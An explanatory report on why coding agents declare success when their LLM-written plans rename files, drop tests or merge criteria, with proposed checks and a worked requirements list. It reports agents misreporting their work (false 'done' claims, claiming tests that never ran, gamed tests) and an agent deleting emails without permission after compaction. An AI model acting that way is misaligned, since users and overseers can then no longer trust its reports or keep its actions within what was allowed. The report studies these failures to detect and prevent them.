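# Whether LLM-written task plans keep the original requirements, and why agents report success when the plans do not

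## The steps from a request to a completion report

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work by reading files, editing them and running commands, one action at a time. For anything longer than a quick fix, many agents first write a plan and then carry it out. At the end, they write a message about what they did. The person who requested the work may have been away the whole time, and Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that this message often becomes the main account of what changed.

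A language model that rewrites a request as a list of steps may change a file name, merge three conditions into one, or leave a condition out. An agent that follows the altered list also takes its checks from it, so the checks can pass and the agent can report success without having produced what the person asked for.

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a small example of such a failure from start to finish. Someone asks for a command-line program in a file named hello.py, with a unit test in test_hello.py. The plan names the program file hellopy.py and omits the test. The agent builds hellopy.py, every check in the plan passes, and the agent reports that it is done. A separate check against the original request finds no hello.py.

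### What each step passes on

The *request* is the original text that describes what to build, and it is the standard for every later step. It contains *acceptance criteria*, which are yes-or-no conditions on the finished work, and *identifiers*, which are the exact names it specifies for files, functions, endpoints or fields. The request for hello.py has two identifiers and, when spelled out, four criteria: hello.py exists, it runs, test_hello.py exists, and the test passes.

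By this point, anything the person wanted but did not write down is already lost. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into a benchmark where coding agents make other agents to a specification. The builder receives a goal, an interface contract, constraints, some resources and at most a handful of example cases. The specification does not list the cases that the finished agent will face in use.

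The *planner*, a model call, then turns the request into steps. The *executor* is the agent that carries them out, and the two may be the same model. In Deng's system the planner runs once, at the start, and produces a finite-state machine: an ordered set of states, with rules for when the run may move from one to the next. Each state has a *gate*, an executable check that must pass before the step counts as done. For the hello.py job the planner wrote three gates, which check whether hellopy.py exists, is executable and runs. The planner left out the test, but the remaining steps still form a coherent job, so nothing in the plan shows the executor that anything is missing.

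In its course material, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, advises engineers to ask for a plan that names the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that prove the change works. It also advises them to revise the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone. Engineers who followed this advice might notice that the defective plan lacks a test, but they probably wouldn't notice the wrong file name. Someone who hadn't seen the conversation could easily build hellopy.py from the plan and would have no reason to find the name odd.

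How much of the request reaches the executor depends on the system. In Deng's, each step starts in a fresh session that loads only a saved state. That state includes the text of the goal, so the executor can still read the words "hello.py", although only the gates decide whether the run may finish. Claude Code's subagents, helper agents to which a main agent hands part of a job, may see less of the request. According to Anthropic's documentation, an ordinary subagent starts without the main agent's conversation, and the main agent passes it only a prompt. If that prompt names hellopy.py and points to no file with the original wording, the subagent has nothing to compare the name with.

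The executor then writes the code and runs the gates. The record keeps only the result of each gate, without the condition it was meant to check. It shows three passes, and it would look the same if a gate had passed on the wrong file.

Deng gives a formal definition of the property that this plan lacks. Let G be the goal and let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the conditions that the gates test. The plan has *plan coverage* if

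g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ g₃ ⇒ G,

that is, if the truth of all the gate conditions together guarantees that the work meets the request. Once hellopy.py exists and runs, the three conditions are true and G is false, so the implication fails. A *plan defect* is a difference between request and plan that breaks plan coverage. (A plan can use other words than the request, or add steps to it, and have no defect in this sense.) Deng's argument also needs two conditions on the execution side: a gate must pass only when its condition really holds, and the system must declare completion only after the gates have run and passed. Both hold in the hello.py case. More disciplined execution of this plan would have produced the same wrong file.

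After writing the code, the agent reports to the user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes this final report from the stated plan and the log of executed tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software logs each tool call as the agent makes it. Someone who reads only the report sees "done" and no list of files, so they may never see the name hellopy.py. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different repository from the one that the pull request tracked. Agents that read other agents' reports have the same limited view. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the parent agent receives only a subagent's final message, not its intermediate tool calls and results.

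The last step, when present, is a check by an *independent oracle*, a procedure that decides whether the result meets the request. Its makers build it without the plan and hide it from the agent. Deng's oracles have no access to the tests that the agent wrote, and Wang and colleagues keep their held-out cases and scoring rules out of the builder's workspace. A *self-test* is a test that the executing agent wrote or chose for its own work. A self-test that follows the defective plan would load hellopy.py and pass, but the oracle would fail the result because there is no hello.py. An oracle that examines only the finished files cannot show at which step the name changed, and no oracle can be better than its author's reading of the request.

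### Five cases that are easy to confuse

A *false success* is a claim of completion when the work does not meet the request. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer a refund has been processed when the database has no record of one. Deng calls the same outcome "fabrication", which suggests that the agent made something up. The agent in the hello.py run made nothing up, so this report uses more precise terms.

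In a *sincere false success*, the agent's claim of success is false, but everything the agent could see in its plan and gates supported it. For example, the agent gives a file the wrong name, hellopy.py, passes all three gates and reports "done". "Sincere" describes the match between the claim and that evidence, not the agent's beliefs, intentions or any other inner state, so an outsider can check it by comparing the report with the plan and the gate results. If the request is still in the agent's context, as it is in Deng's system, then evidence against "done" was also available, and a definition that covered the whole context might classify the case differently. The narrower definition seems more useful for finding a remedy, because it shows that more careful reporting on the gates would not have exposed the wrong file name.

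Suppose instead that the agent reports "test_hello.py passes" but its log contains no test run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call a claim an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it, as when an agent claims to have read a file it never opened. Their definition requires no inference about intent and doesn't depend on whether the work is correct. The claim about the test would be false even if hello.py were flawless. Wang and colleagues use a similar standard when they audit builders' final reports. They count a report as unsupported only if the builder's records contradict it, so a failure on hidden cases is not enough by itself.

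Yang and colleagues use a wider net, which also takes in claims that go beyond what the records establish. One of their agents tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the real client and then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The test had passed, but it had never touched the services on which a real start depends. A gap of this kind leaves open whether the claim is false, and it takes a further check to find out. (In that session the user tried it, and the plugin hung.)

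Gaming a test means satisfying a check in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent might write a hello.py that prints the expected line only when the test calls it. Here the check specifies the right file and behaviour, so the fault is in the code. The hellopy.py case is different because the code does everything the gates test for, and the gates themselves are wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a problem related to gaming, in which an agent passes the visible examples but misses the intent behind them. This can presumably happen through overfitting, where the code fits the few visible cases too closely, without any attempt to game the test.

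An *honest stall* is a run that stops without claiming success. For example, an agent that cannot get test_hello.py to pass stops and reports the job as unfinished. The work falls short of the request, but nobody has been misled. Advani's category of "honest failure" is similar and includes runs in which the agent hands the customer over to a human. An *underclaim* is a run that produces a correct result but does not claim success, for instance because time ran out before the last gate had run.

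Even a correct plan doesn't help if the executor doesn't follow it. For example, the plan may name hello.py and its test, but the agent writes hello.py and skips the test. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, point out that the plan in an agent's instructions is in practice only advisory. Nothing enforces it, and the model chooses each action from its current context, which fills up with error messages and file contents during the run. They measure *plan compliance*, how closely the executor follows the plan, by combining three fractions: the share of the planned phases that occur at all, the share that first occur in the right order, and a third fraction that falls when the run contains phases the plan does not. In one of their examples, a bug-fixing run goes straight from finding the code to patching it. It scores 0.5 on the first fraction because it skips two of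 the four planned phases, reproducing the bug before the patch and validating the patch afterwards. All three fractions compare the run with the plan, not with the request, so an agent that built hellopy.py exactly as planned would get full marks even if the request was for hello.py.

The five cases can occur together. For example, an agent may depart from the plan by skipping the test, then make a contradicted claim by reporting that the test passed.

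### Which check can find which fault

In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) separately score the quality of a plan, the agent's adherence to it, and fulfilment of the user's goal. They note that an agent can strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's request. Their measure of plan quality also covers economy of steps and choice of tools. If "right" means only that a plan has plan coverage, there are four possible cases, since the plan may or may not be right and the executor may or may not follow it.

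| | Executor follows the plan | Executor departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan right** (hello.py and its test) | The work meets the request and "done" is true. There is no fault to find. | The agent skips the test. Detectable by gates, by comparing the log with the plan, and by the oracle if the result suffers. |
| **Plan wrong** (hellopy.py, no test) | All gates pass and "done" is false. Detectable by a plan audit beforehand and by the oracle afterwards. | The agent goes back to the request and builds hello.py, or fails in some new way. A plan audit can detect the defect, gates and log can detect the departure, and the oracle can judge the result. |

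A *plan audit* compares the plan with the request before execution. It can find the fault in both cells of the lower row, since that fault exists before any code is written. It does not test whether the executor will follow a good plan.

Gates catch departures from the plan if the skipped step has a gate and the system enforces it. They can't catch an error in a plan that the executor follows, because they are part of that plan. They can also reject correct work when the executor departs from a wrong plan. For example, if the person asked for hello.py but the plan lists hellopy.py, an agent that builds hello.py will fail the gate, and if the system enforces its gates, the run will end without a claim of success. The same agent would also get a lower plan compliance score. Anthropic's course material describes a later review that compares the finished code change with the approved plan. A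 reviewer who used only the plan would accept hellopy.py and question hello.py.

How well a reviewer, human or model, can check the report depends on which records the reviewer has. A reviewer with the log can catch the claim "test_hello.py passes" when no test ran, whichever cell the run belongs to. In the sincere case, the log and the report agree, so the reviewer would also need the request to see that anything was wrong.

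The oracle can expose a wrong result in any cell of the table, if it tests the criterion at issue. It is also the check most likely to expose a gamed test, because the agent has never seen the oracle's cases and cannot shape its code to them. Gamed tests fit the table badly, since the agent may have nominally carried out every planned step. But the oracle can also pass a run that reaches the right end state while violating the required procedure. Advani discusses such runs, which Cao and colleagues call "corrupt success". For example, if the plan requires the agent to run the test before it finishes, and the agent writes a correct hello.py and test_hello.py but never runs the test, the oracle will pass the work and the omission will be visible only in the log.

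## Writing requirements that a plan can be checked against

Plan audits and independent oracles both use the request as their standard, but people usually write requests as prose, which is hard to check work against. A reader of "write a module that removes duplicate URLs, ignoring trivial differences, with tests" can't tell how many conditions it contains. So before planning starts, someone has to turn the request into a numbered list of acceptance criteria and a list of exact identifiers, and mark any questions it leaves unanswered.

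A condition can also be lost during this rewriting. If a model drafts the list, the requester should compare it with the original text phrase by phrase, and the original should take precedence wherever the two differ.

### Seven items from one request

The identifiers are the easiest part, as long as the writer copies them from the request instead of retyping them. A workable rule for the criteria is to split a sentence wherever one part could be true while another is false. "Rejects absolute paths and symlinks" is two criteria, because a program may reject absolute paths but still follow symlinks.

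One small task in Deng's test suite asks for a test and a file, urldedup.py, whose function dedup(urls) removes duplicates from a list of web addresses. Two addresses count as duplicates if they differ only in the letter case of the scheme (the "http" part) or the host (the site's name), in a trailing slash, or in the fragment (whatever follows a # sign). The function keeps the original order. Deng only summarizes the request, so the examples and open points below illustrate how a requester might fill it in.

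| No. | Criterion | Example | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file urldedup.py exists. | The name matches character for character. | Its directory |
| 2 | The file defines dedup(urls). | Another program can import dedup and call it on a list. | Whether it must accept inputs other than lists |
| 3 | The letter case of scheme and host makes no difference. | Site.example/a duplicates site.example/a, but site.example/A is a different address. | Whether the http and https versions of an address are duplicates |
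| 4 | A trailing slash makes no difference. | site.example/a/ duplicates site.example/a. | A slash that comes just before a query string |
| 5 | The fragment makes no difference. | site.example/a#top duplicates site.example/a. | Sites that use fragments to address separate pages |
| 6 | The result preserves the order of the input. | The input b, a, b gives b, a. | Which spelling of a duplicate to keep |
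| 7 | A test exists and passes. | The test command reports a pass. | The name of the test file |

The obvious shortcut in Python is to put the addresses in a set, which removes exact repeats. Deng notes that a set keeps variants that differ in case, slash or fragment, and it doesn't preserve order either. Someone who checked the shortcut against "removes duplicate URLs" might well accept it, whereas the list shows that it fails items 3 to 6. (One planner in Deng's experiments wrote a similar shortcut into its plan, under changed names.)

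Item 7 is the weakest of the seven. The agent writes the test itself, and a test that feeds in the same address twice would satisfy the criterion. The requester could strengthen it by asking for at least one test case for each of items 3 to 6.

The last column mixes points that need an answer with points that don't. Any sensible name for the test file will do, so the requester can mark it "planner may choose". But if a later program looks the addresses up in a table, it matters which spelling is kept, so that point needs a mark such as "ask before building".

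Without such marks, an agent may settle an open point with a premise of its own. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) formally defines a related failure, in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement on the task's own terms, then accepts another that meets it only under an added premise. In the paper's example, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered applying new data only to the fields that had failed. It then chose a different design to keep an error that nothing in the task called for keeping. If the list marks the open points, a reviewer can at least see which decisions the agent had no authority to make.

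### Why the list comes before the plan

Comparing a plan's steps with a list of criteria is informative only if the list was written before the steps and stays fixed during the run. If the planner writes both together and misreads hello.py as hellopy.py, the wrong name can end up in both, and the comparison will find no difference. If someone edits the list during the run, the edits can gradually make it match whatever the agent has built.

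*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (Ding and Stevens, 2026) describes how language models helped write 44 single-file Python modules that use only the standard library. Most of the modules replace popular libraries. For each module, the developer first wrote and froze a contract that set out the public interface, the required behaviour, the error handling, the deliberate exclusions and the role of the original library, if there was one. One model session wrote the code, and a separate session wrote tests from the contract without access to the code, so that a misreading of the contract in the code would not carry over into the tests. If the contract proved unclear or wrong, the model recorded a concern and the developer decided what to do.

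Freezing the contract also changed the reviews. When reviewers reviewed the code change without a frozen contract, they raised 19 to 34 findings per module, many of them suggestions for new behaviour, and acting on them lowered compatibility with outside tests by 5.5 percentage points. Once every finding had to refer to a contract clause or to code quality, reviewers raised only 4 or 5 per module and compatibility stayed level. These figures come from calibration runs on matched modules, but Ding and Stevens don't report how many modules they used.

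### What happened where the contracts were loose

Ding and Stevens then ran model-written implementations against human-written test suites that the models could not see during generation. The implementation of yaml, a reader for a standardised data format, passed 67 of 67 tests, and dotenv, which reads configuration files, passed 53 of 56. The implementation of markdown, a text format with ambiguous and extended syntax that the contract did not settle, passed 80 of 110. The two lowest scores were 7 of 36 for retry, which repeats failed operations, and 0 of 13 for filelock.

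The contracts for retry and filelock allowed different parameter names, types and ways of calling the module, and Ding and Stevens judged each implementation valid against its own contract, so the zero for filelock doesn't mean that its locking was broken. The most common mismatch, found in 33 of 40 modules, was that the human tests tried to import names that the contracts had never specified. A test that can't import the function it needs stops before it checks any behaviour.

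It is harder to say how much of this gradient is due to the contracts. Ding and Stevens give test counts for five modules, but they group the modules by how the results diverged and did not first score the contracts for completeness. YAML and dotenv files also follow conventions that have probably appeared many times in any code model's training data, so a thinner contract might have done nearly as well. The paper gives no figures for its stronger claim that tightening a contract improved compatibility more than switching to a better model. The import mismatches are easier to trace to the contract, because the tests needed a name that it did not specify.

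### A missing name or a changed one

A name that the planner changed and a name that the request never specified produce the same symptom, typically an import error, but only the changed name is a plan defect. Checking the request for the expected name distinguishes the two cases. If the name is there, as hello.py was, the planner changed it. If it isn't, the planner had to choose one, and the plan may still have plan coverage. Comparing the plan with the request won't reveal a problem in that case, because the problem is that the request omits the name or the test is too strict.

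In benchmarks built from real software projects, the tests often check requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which test whether models can fix reported problems in Python projects. The task is to make a diagram tool show Python type hints in its output. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the problem report does not include, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. OpenAI had experienced engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced implementation details in this way, and in another 18.8% they checked functionality missing from the description. These shares are probably lower across the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks with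 frequent failures.

Exact wording can matter as much as a function name. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a task in the web framework Django to deprecate a template filter, which means warning users that it will be removed. The test accepts only one exact warning message, which the task description doesn't include, so human annotators judged the test inadequate. A requester who needs that message, perhaps because another program searches for it, should add it to the list of identifiers. Otherwise the test should accept any warning of the right type.

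*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of longer programming tasks, adds written requirements and an interface description to each problem, which are meant to close such gaps. Without these additions, pass rates fell clearly for both models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The paper attributes the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, so it isn't evidence that the models wrote worse code. It is a reason to specify in writing every name the final check depends on, so that the check shows whether the work meets the request.

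### Requirements that the issue text leaves implicit

Sometimes the information missing from a request is in the codebase. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied this with 163 tasks from 31 Python and Java projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request as a user filed it. In one, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complains that importing tab-separated files strips spaces from the ends of values even with trimming switched off. The report doesn't mention that the code for importing comma-separated files overlaps with this code and must keep its current behaviour.

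To find such points, Zhou and colleagues first interviewed ten experienced engineers about what they need to know before they write code. They derived six categories from the answers: functional intent, business rules, technical context, interfaces and protocols, code structure and naming, and the meaning of data structures. Model-based agents then compared each issue with the change that the project's developers accepted, and drafted questions and answers about what the issue had left out. Two of the researchers reviewed every question and answer. They found an average of 4.53 implicit points per task, with a maximum of 8. These figures cover all the points the issues left out, whether or not agents recovered them.

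Zhou and colleagues ran three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with six models each and found that they resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A judge model assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which it went wrong. Depending on the agent and model, requirement failures made up 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, and planning failures made up 5.5% to 17.8%. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled cases. However, counting only the earliest failure raises the share attributed to requirements, because a run that missed an implicit requirement and also contained bad code counts only as a requirement failure.

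The agents were best at recovering intent and scope. They did worse on details close to the code. Codex covered 42.0% of the points on structure and naming and 41.9% of those on data structures, while Claude Code's lowest score was 54.2%, on structure and naming. A requester with limited time might therefore do better to specify names, interfaces and data rules than to explain the purpose at greater length. The agents' work before coding also left out much about constraints and how to validate the change. Claude Code covered 41.6% of those reference points and OpenCode 24.8%.

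This is indirect evidence for writing longer requests, because Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many more tasks the agents would resolve if given the missing points. The agents also could not ask questions. The reference answers come from what the developers did, so despite the reviews, some "requirements" may be one reasonable choice among several.

### How much detail is worth writing

*AM-Bench* (2026) compares the same agents on full requests and on requests where some information is missing or ambiguous. When the constraints were missing, the completion rate was 0.5 percentage points higher than with the full request, but every completed run failed the constraint checks. Agents could hardly be expected to respect constraints they had never seen, but a requester who saw only the completion rate would have thought the shorter request worked better. When context was missing or ambiguous,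 agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, and succeeded no more often.

Detailed requirements have drawbacks too. Ding and Stevens don't report how long their contracts took to write. A criterion that fixes something irrelevant, such as the wording of a minor warning, can make a good solution fail. A long list also gives a plan more ways to fail an audit. Deng's audit blocked plans from two of four stronger planners on the urldedup job, and from three of the four on a path-handling job that must reject many kinds of input. The plans lacked a gate for some of the clauses, but Deng counts these blocks as too strict because the executor would have written acceptable code anyway.

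*RealSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents under realistic user requests, suggests that a request should at least state the desired behaviour for a bug fix and the motivation for a new feature. That seems enough for a small change that someone watches the agent make. The case for the full list is much stronger if the agent will work unattended or another person will test the result, because no one will be watching to notice a wrong name.

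One reason people omit the desired behaviour or the motivation, according to *RealSWE*, is that they don't always know it themselves. A template with more fields won't help them, but the agent can ask a few targeted questions before it starts. *SWE-Clar* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent questions a simulated client before it builds new software. It scores the agent's answers about the requirements separately from the code. If the client has no answer, the accurate entry is "undecided", perhaps with a provisional choice that is easy to reverse. For the urldedup job, the agent could treat http and https addresses as different for now and keep that rule in one place in the code.

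*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes users who leave decisions to the agent and others who change the goal halfway through. A frozen list can accommodate such changes if they are made in the list first and then carried into the plan. For example, if the requester decides that http and https addresses are duplicates after all, item 3 gets a new dated version, and the old plan needs to be audited against it before work continues.

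## How plans change names and merge or drop criteria

A good list of criteria helps only if the planner carries every item into the plan. There is little direct evidence of planners failing to do this, and most of it comes from *Goal-Autopilot*, the source of the hello.py example. Deng released it as a single-author preprint in June 2026 and identified the language models only by tier, such as "frontier small" or "weak proprietary".

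The early experiments, which Deng calls the development corpus, consist of 84 task runs, consistent with seven small Python jobs in each of 12 configurations. (An overview in the paper lists 1,008 runs, apparently from multiplying 12 by 84.) Some configurations used Autopilot, Deng's system of planner and gates. Others used ReAct, a simpler arrangement in which the agent works directly from the request and decides when to stop.

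In five runs, the independent oracle rejected work recorded as a success. Deng rechecked these and excluded two. In one, the code was correct but in an unexpected folder. In the other, the agent had written no Python file, and the test software had counted its clean exit as a claim of success. The remaining three false successes all came from Autopilot runs with one weak planner, W1.

W1's seven Autopilot runs produced those three false successes, two correct results and two stalls with no claim of success. Under ReAct, the same model got six of the seven jobs right, including the three that had ended in false successes. One run per job is very little evidence, but it suggests that W1 could write these programs and that the trouble began when it had to write a plan first.

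### What the three plans lost

In the plan for hello.py, the file became hellopy.py and the test disappeared. The other two plans lost more.

One job was to write a file, safearith.py, with a function eval_arith(s) that evaluates an arithmetic expression in a string, for example "2*(3+4)". The function had to handle the basic operators, parentheses and negative numbers, and reject everything else, such as function calls and import statements. These rejections matter because the easy solution in Python is to pass the string to the built-in eval, which also runs any other code an attacker puts in it. The job also required a test file.

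W1's plan changed the file name to safearithpy.py and defined the finished work as a function called add that adds integers. The code was one line that returned a + b. The function can't evaluate "2*(3+4)", though a hostile string can't do much harm to it because it only adds two numbers.

The third plan, for removing duplicate web addresses, renamed the file urldedup.py to urldeduppy.py and the function dedup(urls) to deduplicate(urls). The function's body was list(dict.fromkeys(urls)), a common Python idiom. It removes duplicates by making each address a dictionary key, which can appear only once, and then turning the keys back into a list.

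This plan fails items 1 and 2 of the seven-item list in the previous section because the file and the function have the wrong names. It fails items 3, 4 and 5 because the code treats two addresses as duplicates only if every character matches. Given Site.example/a, site.example/a, site.example/a/ and site.example/a#top, the function returns all four, although they count as one address under the request. Item 6, the order of the results, is correct only by luck, because Python dictionaries keep keys in the order they were added and no gate checked the order. If W1 had chosen a set, the order could have changed and the same gates would still have passed. In summarizing the plan, Deng doesn't mention whether it kept item 7, a test.

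All three plans change a name and also leave out criteria. This can mislead someone who tries to repair the result, because the wrong name causes the first visible error. If they renamed the file and the function in the duplicates job, the program would import without trouble but still fail items 3 to 5.

### Four kinds of defect

Deng describes plans that alter file names and plans that compress several requirements into one. The paper's examples fit better into four groups: changed names, changed numbers, merged criteria, and dropped criteria. Changing a number is a different problem from changing a name, and a merged criterion is still partly present in the plan, unlike a dropped one.

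| Defect | Examples from W1's plans | How it shows in the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Altered identifier | hello.py becomes hellopy.py; dedup becomes deduplicate; safe_join becomes join_safe | Another program can't find the file or function, so the error usually appears at once. |
| Changed value | A range of 1–15 becomes 1–100 | The program runs but gives the wrong output. |
| Merged criteria | Five rules for rejecting unsafe paths become one gate | The program handles some of the cases and misses others. |
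| Dropped criterion | The test for hello.py disappears | Nothing looks wrong until someone checks for the missing item. |

The changed range comes from FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints numbers and replaces some of them with words. This example and join_safe come from a later run of the same jobs, in which a second model compared W1's plans with the requests. That model also reported that a plan for a shared counter had no gate for thread safety (correct counting when several parts of a program update the counter at once) and that the plan for the duplicates job was empty. Deng's system stopped these runs before the agent wrote any code, so they are evidence of defective plans but not of false successes.

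W1's plans also varied between runs. In the first run, its plans for the counter and FizzBuzz jobs were good enough to succeed, but in another it changed the file name in six of the seven plans. A planner that gets a job right once may therefore get it wrong the next time, even if the request is the same.

The merged criteria come from a job involving a function that safely joins a folder and a path. The function had to reject five kinds of input: paths with ".." (which can lead out of the folder), absolute paths, symbolic links, drive letters, and NUL bytes (special characters that can cut a file name short). W1's plan merged these into a single gate, which checked that the function raises a ValueError, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value.

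Let rᵢ mean that the function rejects inputs of kind i. The request requires

r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ r₃ ∧ r₄ ∧ r₅,

but a gate that tries one bad input can establish only

r₁ ∨ r₂ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₄ ∨ r₅,

that is, that the function rejects at least one of the five kinds. A function that rejects ".." and nothing else could pass this gate and still accept /etc/passwd, an absolute path to a system file.

Deng's main text uses this plan to help explain the three false successes, but it isn't one of the three archived cases, which are the hello.py, arithmetic and duplicates jobs. W1's two correct results were the counter and FizzBuzz, so the path job must have been one of the two stalls in that set of runs. The example may come from a different run. It is reasonable evidence that W1 merged the criteria, but weaker evidence that the merger led to a false claim of success.

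Stronger planners also leave out clauses, as they did in the plans that Deng's audit blocked. Those plans were defective in the strict sense, because code could break one of the missing clauses and still pass every gate. Altered file names seem more specific to W1, and Deng found none in the other planners' work in the development corpus.

### Possible causes

The obvious explanation for hellopy.py is a copying error, which even strong models make. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that frontier models often failed to reproduce strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The paper conjectures that a model keeps track of its position by looking for the place in the source that matches what it has just written, rather than by counting. If the source repeats itself, several places match.

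*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) similarly found that frontier models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. When Qwen3.5 models had to copy 300 identical characters, their recorded errors included an output that was too long, one that stopped early and one that was empty. These results make a simple copying error less likely in Deng's cases, because "hello.py" has only eight characters and hardly any repetition.

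The errors in the file names also look too regular to be random. In all three archived plans, the name loses its dot and gains a second ".py". W1 might have turned "hello.py" into a label without punctuation, "hellopy", and then added the file extension to get "hellopy.py". That is only a guess, but it fits all three names. The other models went through the same planning step without producing such names, which is evidence against a bug in Deng's software. W1 could copy the names correctly, since it did so when it worked without a plan.

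Paraphrase is a better explanation for the function names. "Deduplicate" means the same as "dedup", so the change would be harmless in ordinary prose, but a program that calls dedup will fail if the function is named deduplicate. The change in FizzBuzz may have a related cause, with W1 writing down the best-known version of the exercise, which runs to 100. Familiarity doesn't explain join_safe, though. Popular Python web libraries have functions called safe_join, so familiarity should have helped W1 get that name right.

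*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that training rewards models for helpful, concise answers, which may make them more likely to summarise text that they should copy. It adds that models process numbers in fragments, which makes small changes easy. The paper is about long blocks of data in code, and it does not measure these causes. But its remedy, letting ordinary software write out exact values, would work for names too. A planning tool could copy the identifiers from the list of criteria straight into the gates, so that the planner never has to retype them.

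The remaining possible explanation is the plan's format. Deng's planner had to write the steps and gates, and also summarise the finished work in one line. Five rejection rules are hard to fit into one line, and a plan needs only a single general gate to be formally complete. This could explain both the merged path rules and the missing clauses in the stronger planners' work. Deng didn't vary the plan format or the length of the requests, so the experiments can't confirm it.

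### Evidence from summaries

The closest measurements of this kind of compression come from summaries of long sessions. A model can only work with a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches that limit, the software uses a model to summarise the work so far and replaces the old text with the summary, a process developers call compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether summaries of long sessions keep side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task, such as "show me the draft before sending anything". When they inserted such instructions into sessions, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of another 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issues.

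In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the user's instruction.

These rates are far too pessimistic for plans. Most of the summarisers were fairly small models, and they had to reduce about 100,000 tokens of text. On one set of sessions, the better summarisers kept about 90% of the constraints when the text was 10,000 tokens long. The summaries stayed about the same length as the input grew, so they left out a much larger share of the longer texts. A typical request for a software job is shorter than any of these inputs, and the planner may not need to compress it much.

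In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: they couldn't copy it, they couldn't use the internet, and the new code had to be original. The first summary of the conversation left out about one rule on average, and after ten such compactions about two were missing. The agents lost less of the task itself because they could reread their own files, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation.

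On real coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection, the summaries did better, keeping 81% of 269 constraints and 93.8% of feature requirements. Instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared around six times as often as requirements about what to build. This doesn't match Deng's cases very well. W1's plans lost file names, functions and required behaviour, which all describe what to build, so a tendency to drop side instructions can't be the main explanation.

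The remedy that Wang and colleagues tested for compaction may still work for plans. They had a separate component collect the constraints and attach them to the summary unchanged, which raised retention to over 90%. The equivalent for a plan would be to give the executor the original list of criteria along with the steps.

Evidence on plans themselves is mostly anecdotal. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) includes a case in which a model had a correct plan for a research task but lost a mandatory step, extracting numbers from text, when it refined the plan. In another of its examples, refinement corrected a faulty plan. In *AI agents say "COMPLETED" after doing 80% of the job*, a developer's account of several projects, Dudek reports that an agent attributed its incomplete work to compression and described its plan as an abstraction of the specification. That account agrees with the compression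 theory, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is conjecture, and Dudek had no independent way to check it.

### Valid plans for the wrong goal

Automated planning systems, like coding agents, can carry out a plan correctly and still miss the request. This older branch of AI makes the problem easier to see because it separates stating the goal from searching for a solution. In its standard language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), one file describes the possible actions, and another contains the objects, the starting situation, the goal and sometimes a quantity to minimise. A planning program then searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal. Other software can prove that the series works, but only for the goal written in the file.

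In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues had language models write the second file from a description in ordinary English. The system accepted a file if it was well formed, a planning program could solve it, and another language model judged it faithful to the description. The researchers then compared the file with a reference version, ignoring differences in object names.

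On problems with time limits or numerical quantities, the system accepted 98.3% of the files from GPT-5.5, but only 6.7% matched the reference. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. Typical errors were missing starting values and a missing or incorrect quantity to minimise. For example, if the description asks for the route that uses the least fuel and the file leaves that out, a planning program can return a valid route that wastes fuel.

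The gap between the two figures exaggerates the number of real errors because, as Rosa and colleagues warn, a file can differ from the reference and still describe the task correctly. They checked 24 files by hand and found that 3 of the 12 that the judging model had accepted were unfaithful to the description. That sample is small, but it is a more realistic guide than the comparison with the reference to how often an accepted file is wrong.

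Both models were also much better at simpler problems, such as stacking blocks. Where the researchers could test whether two files had the same meaning, all of Opus 4.7's files matched, as did 93.2% to 100% of GPT-5.5's, depending on the data set and on whether the prompt included an example. Strong models can evidently translate a simple request while losing very little.

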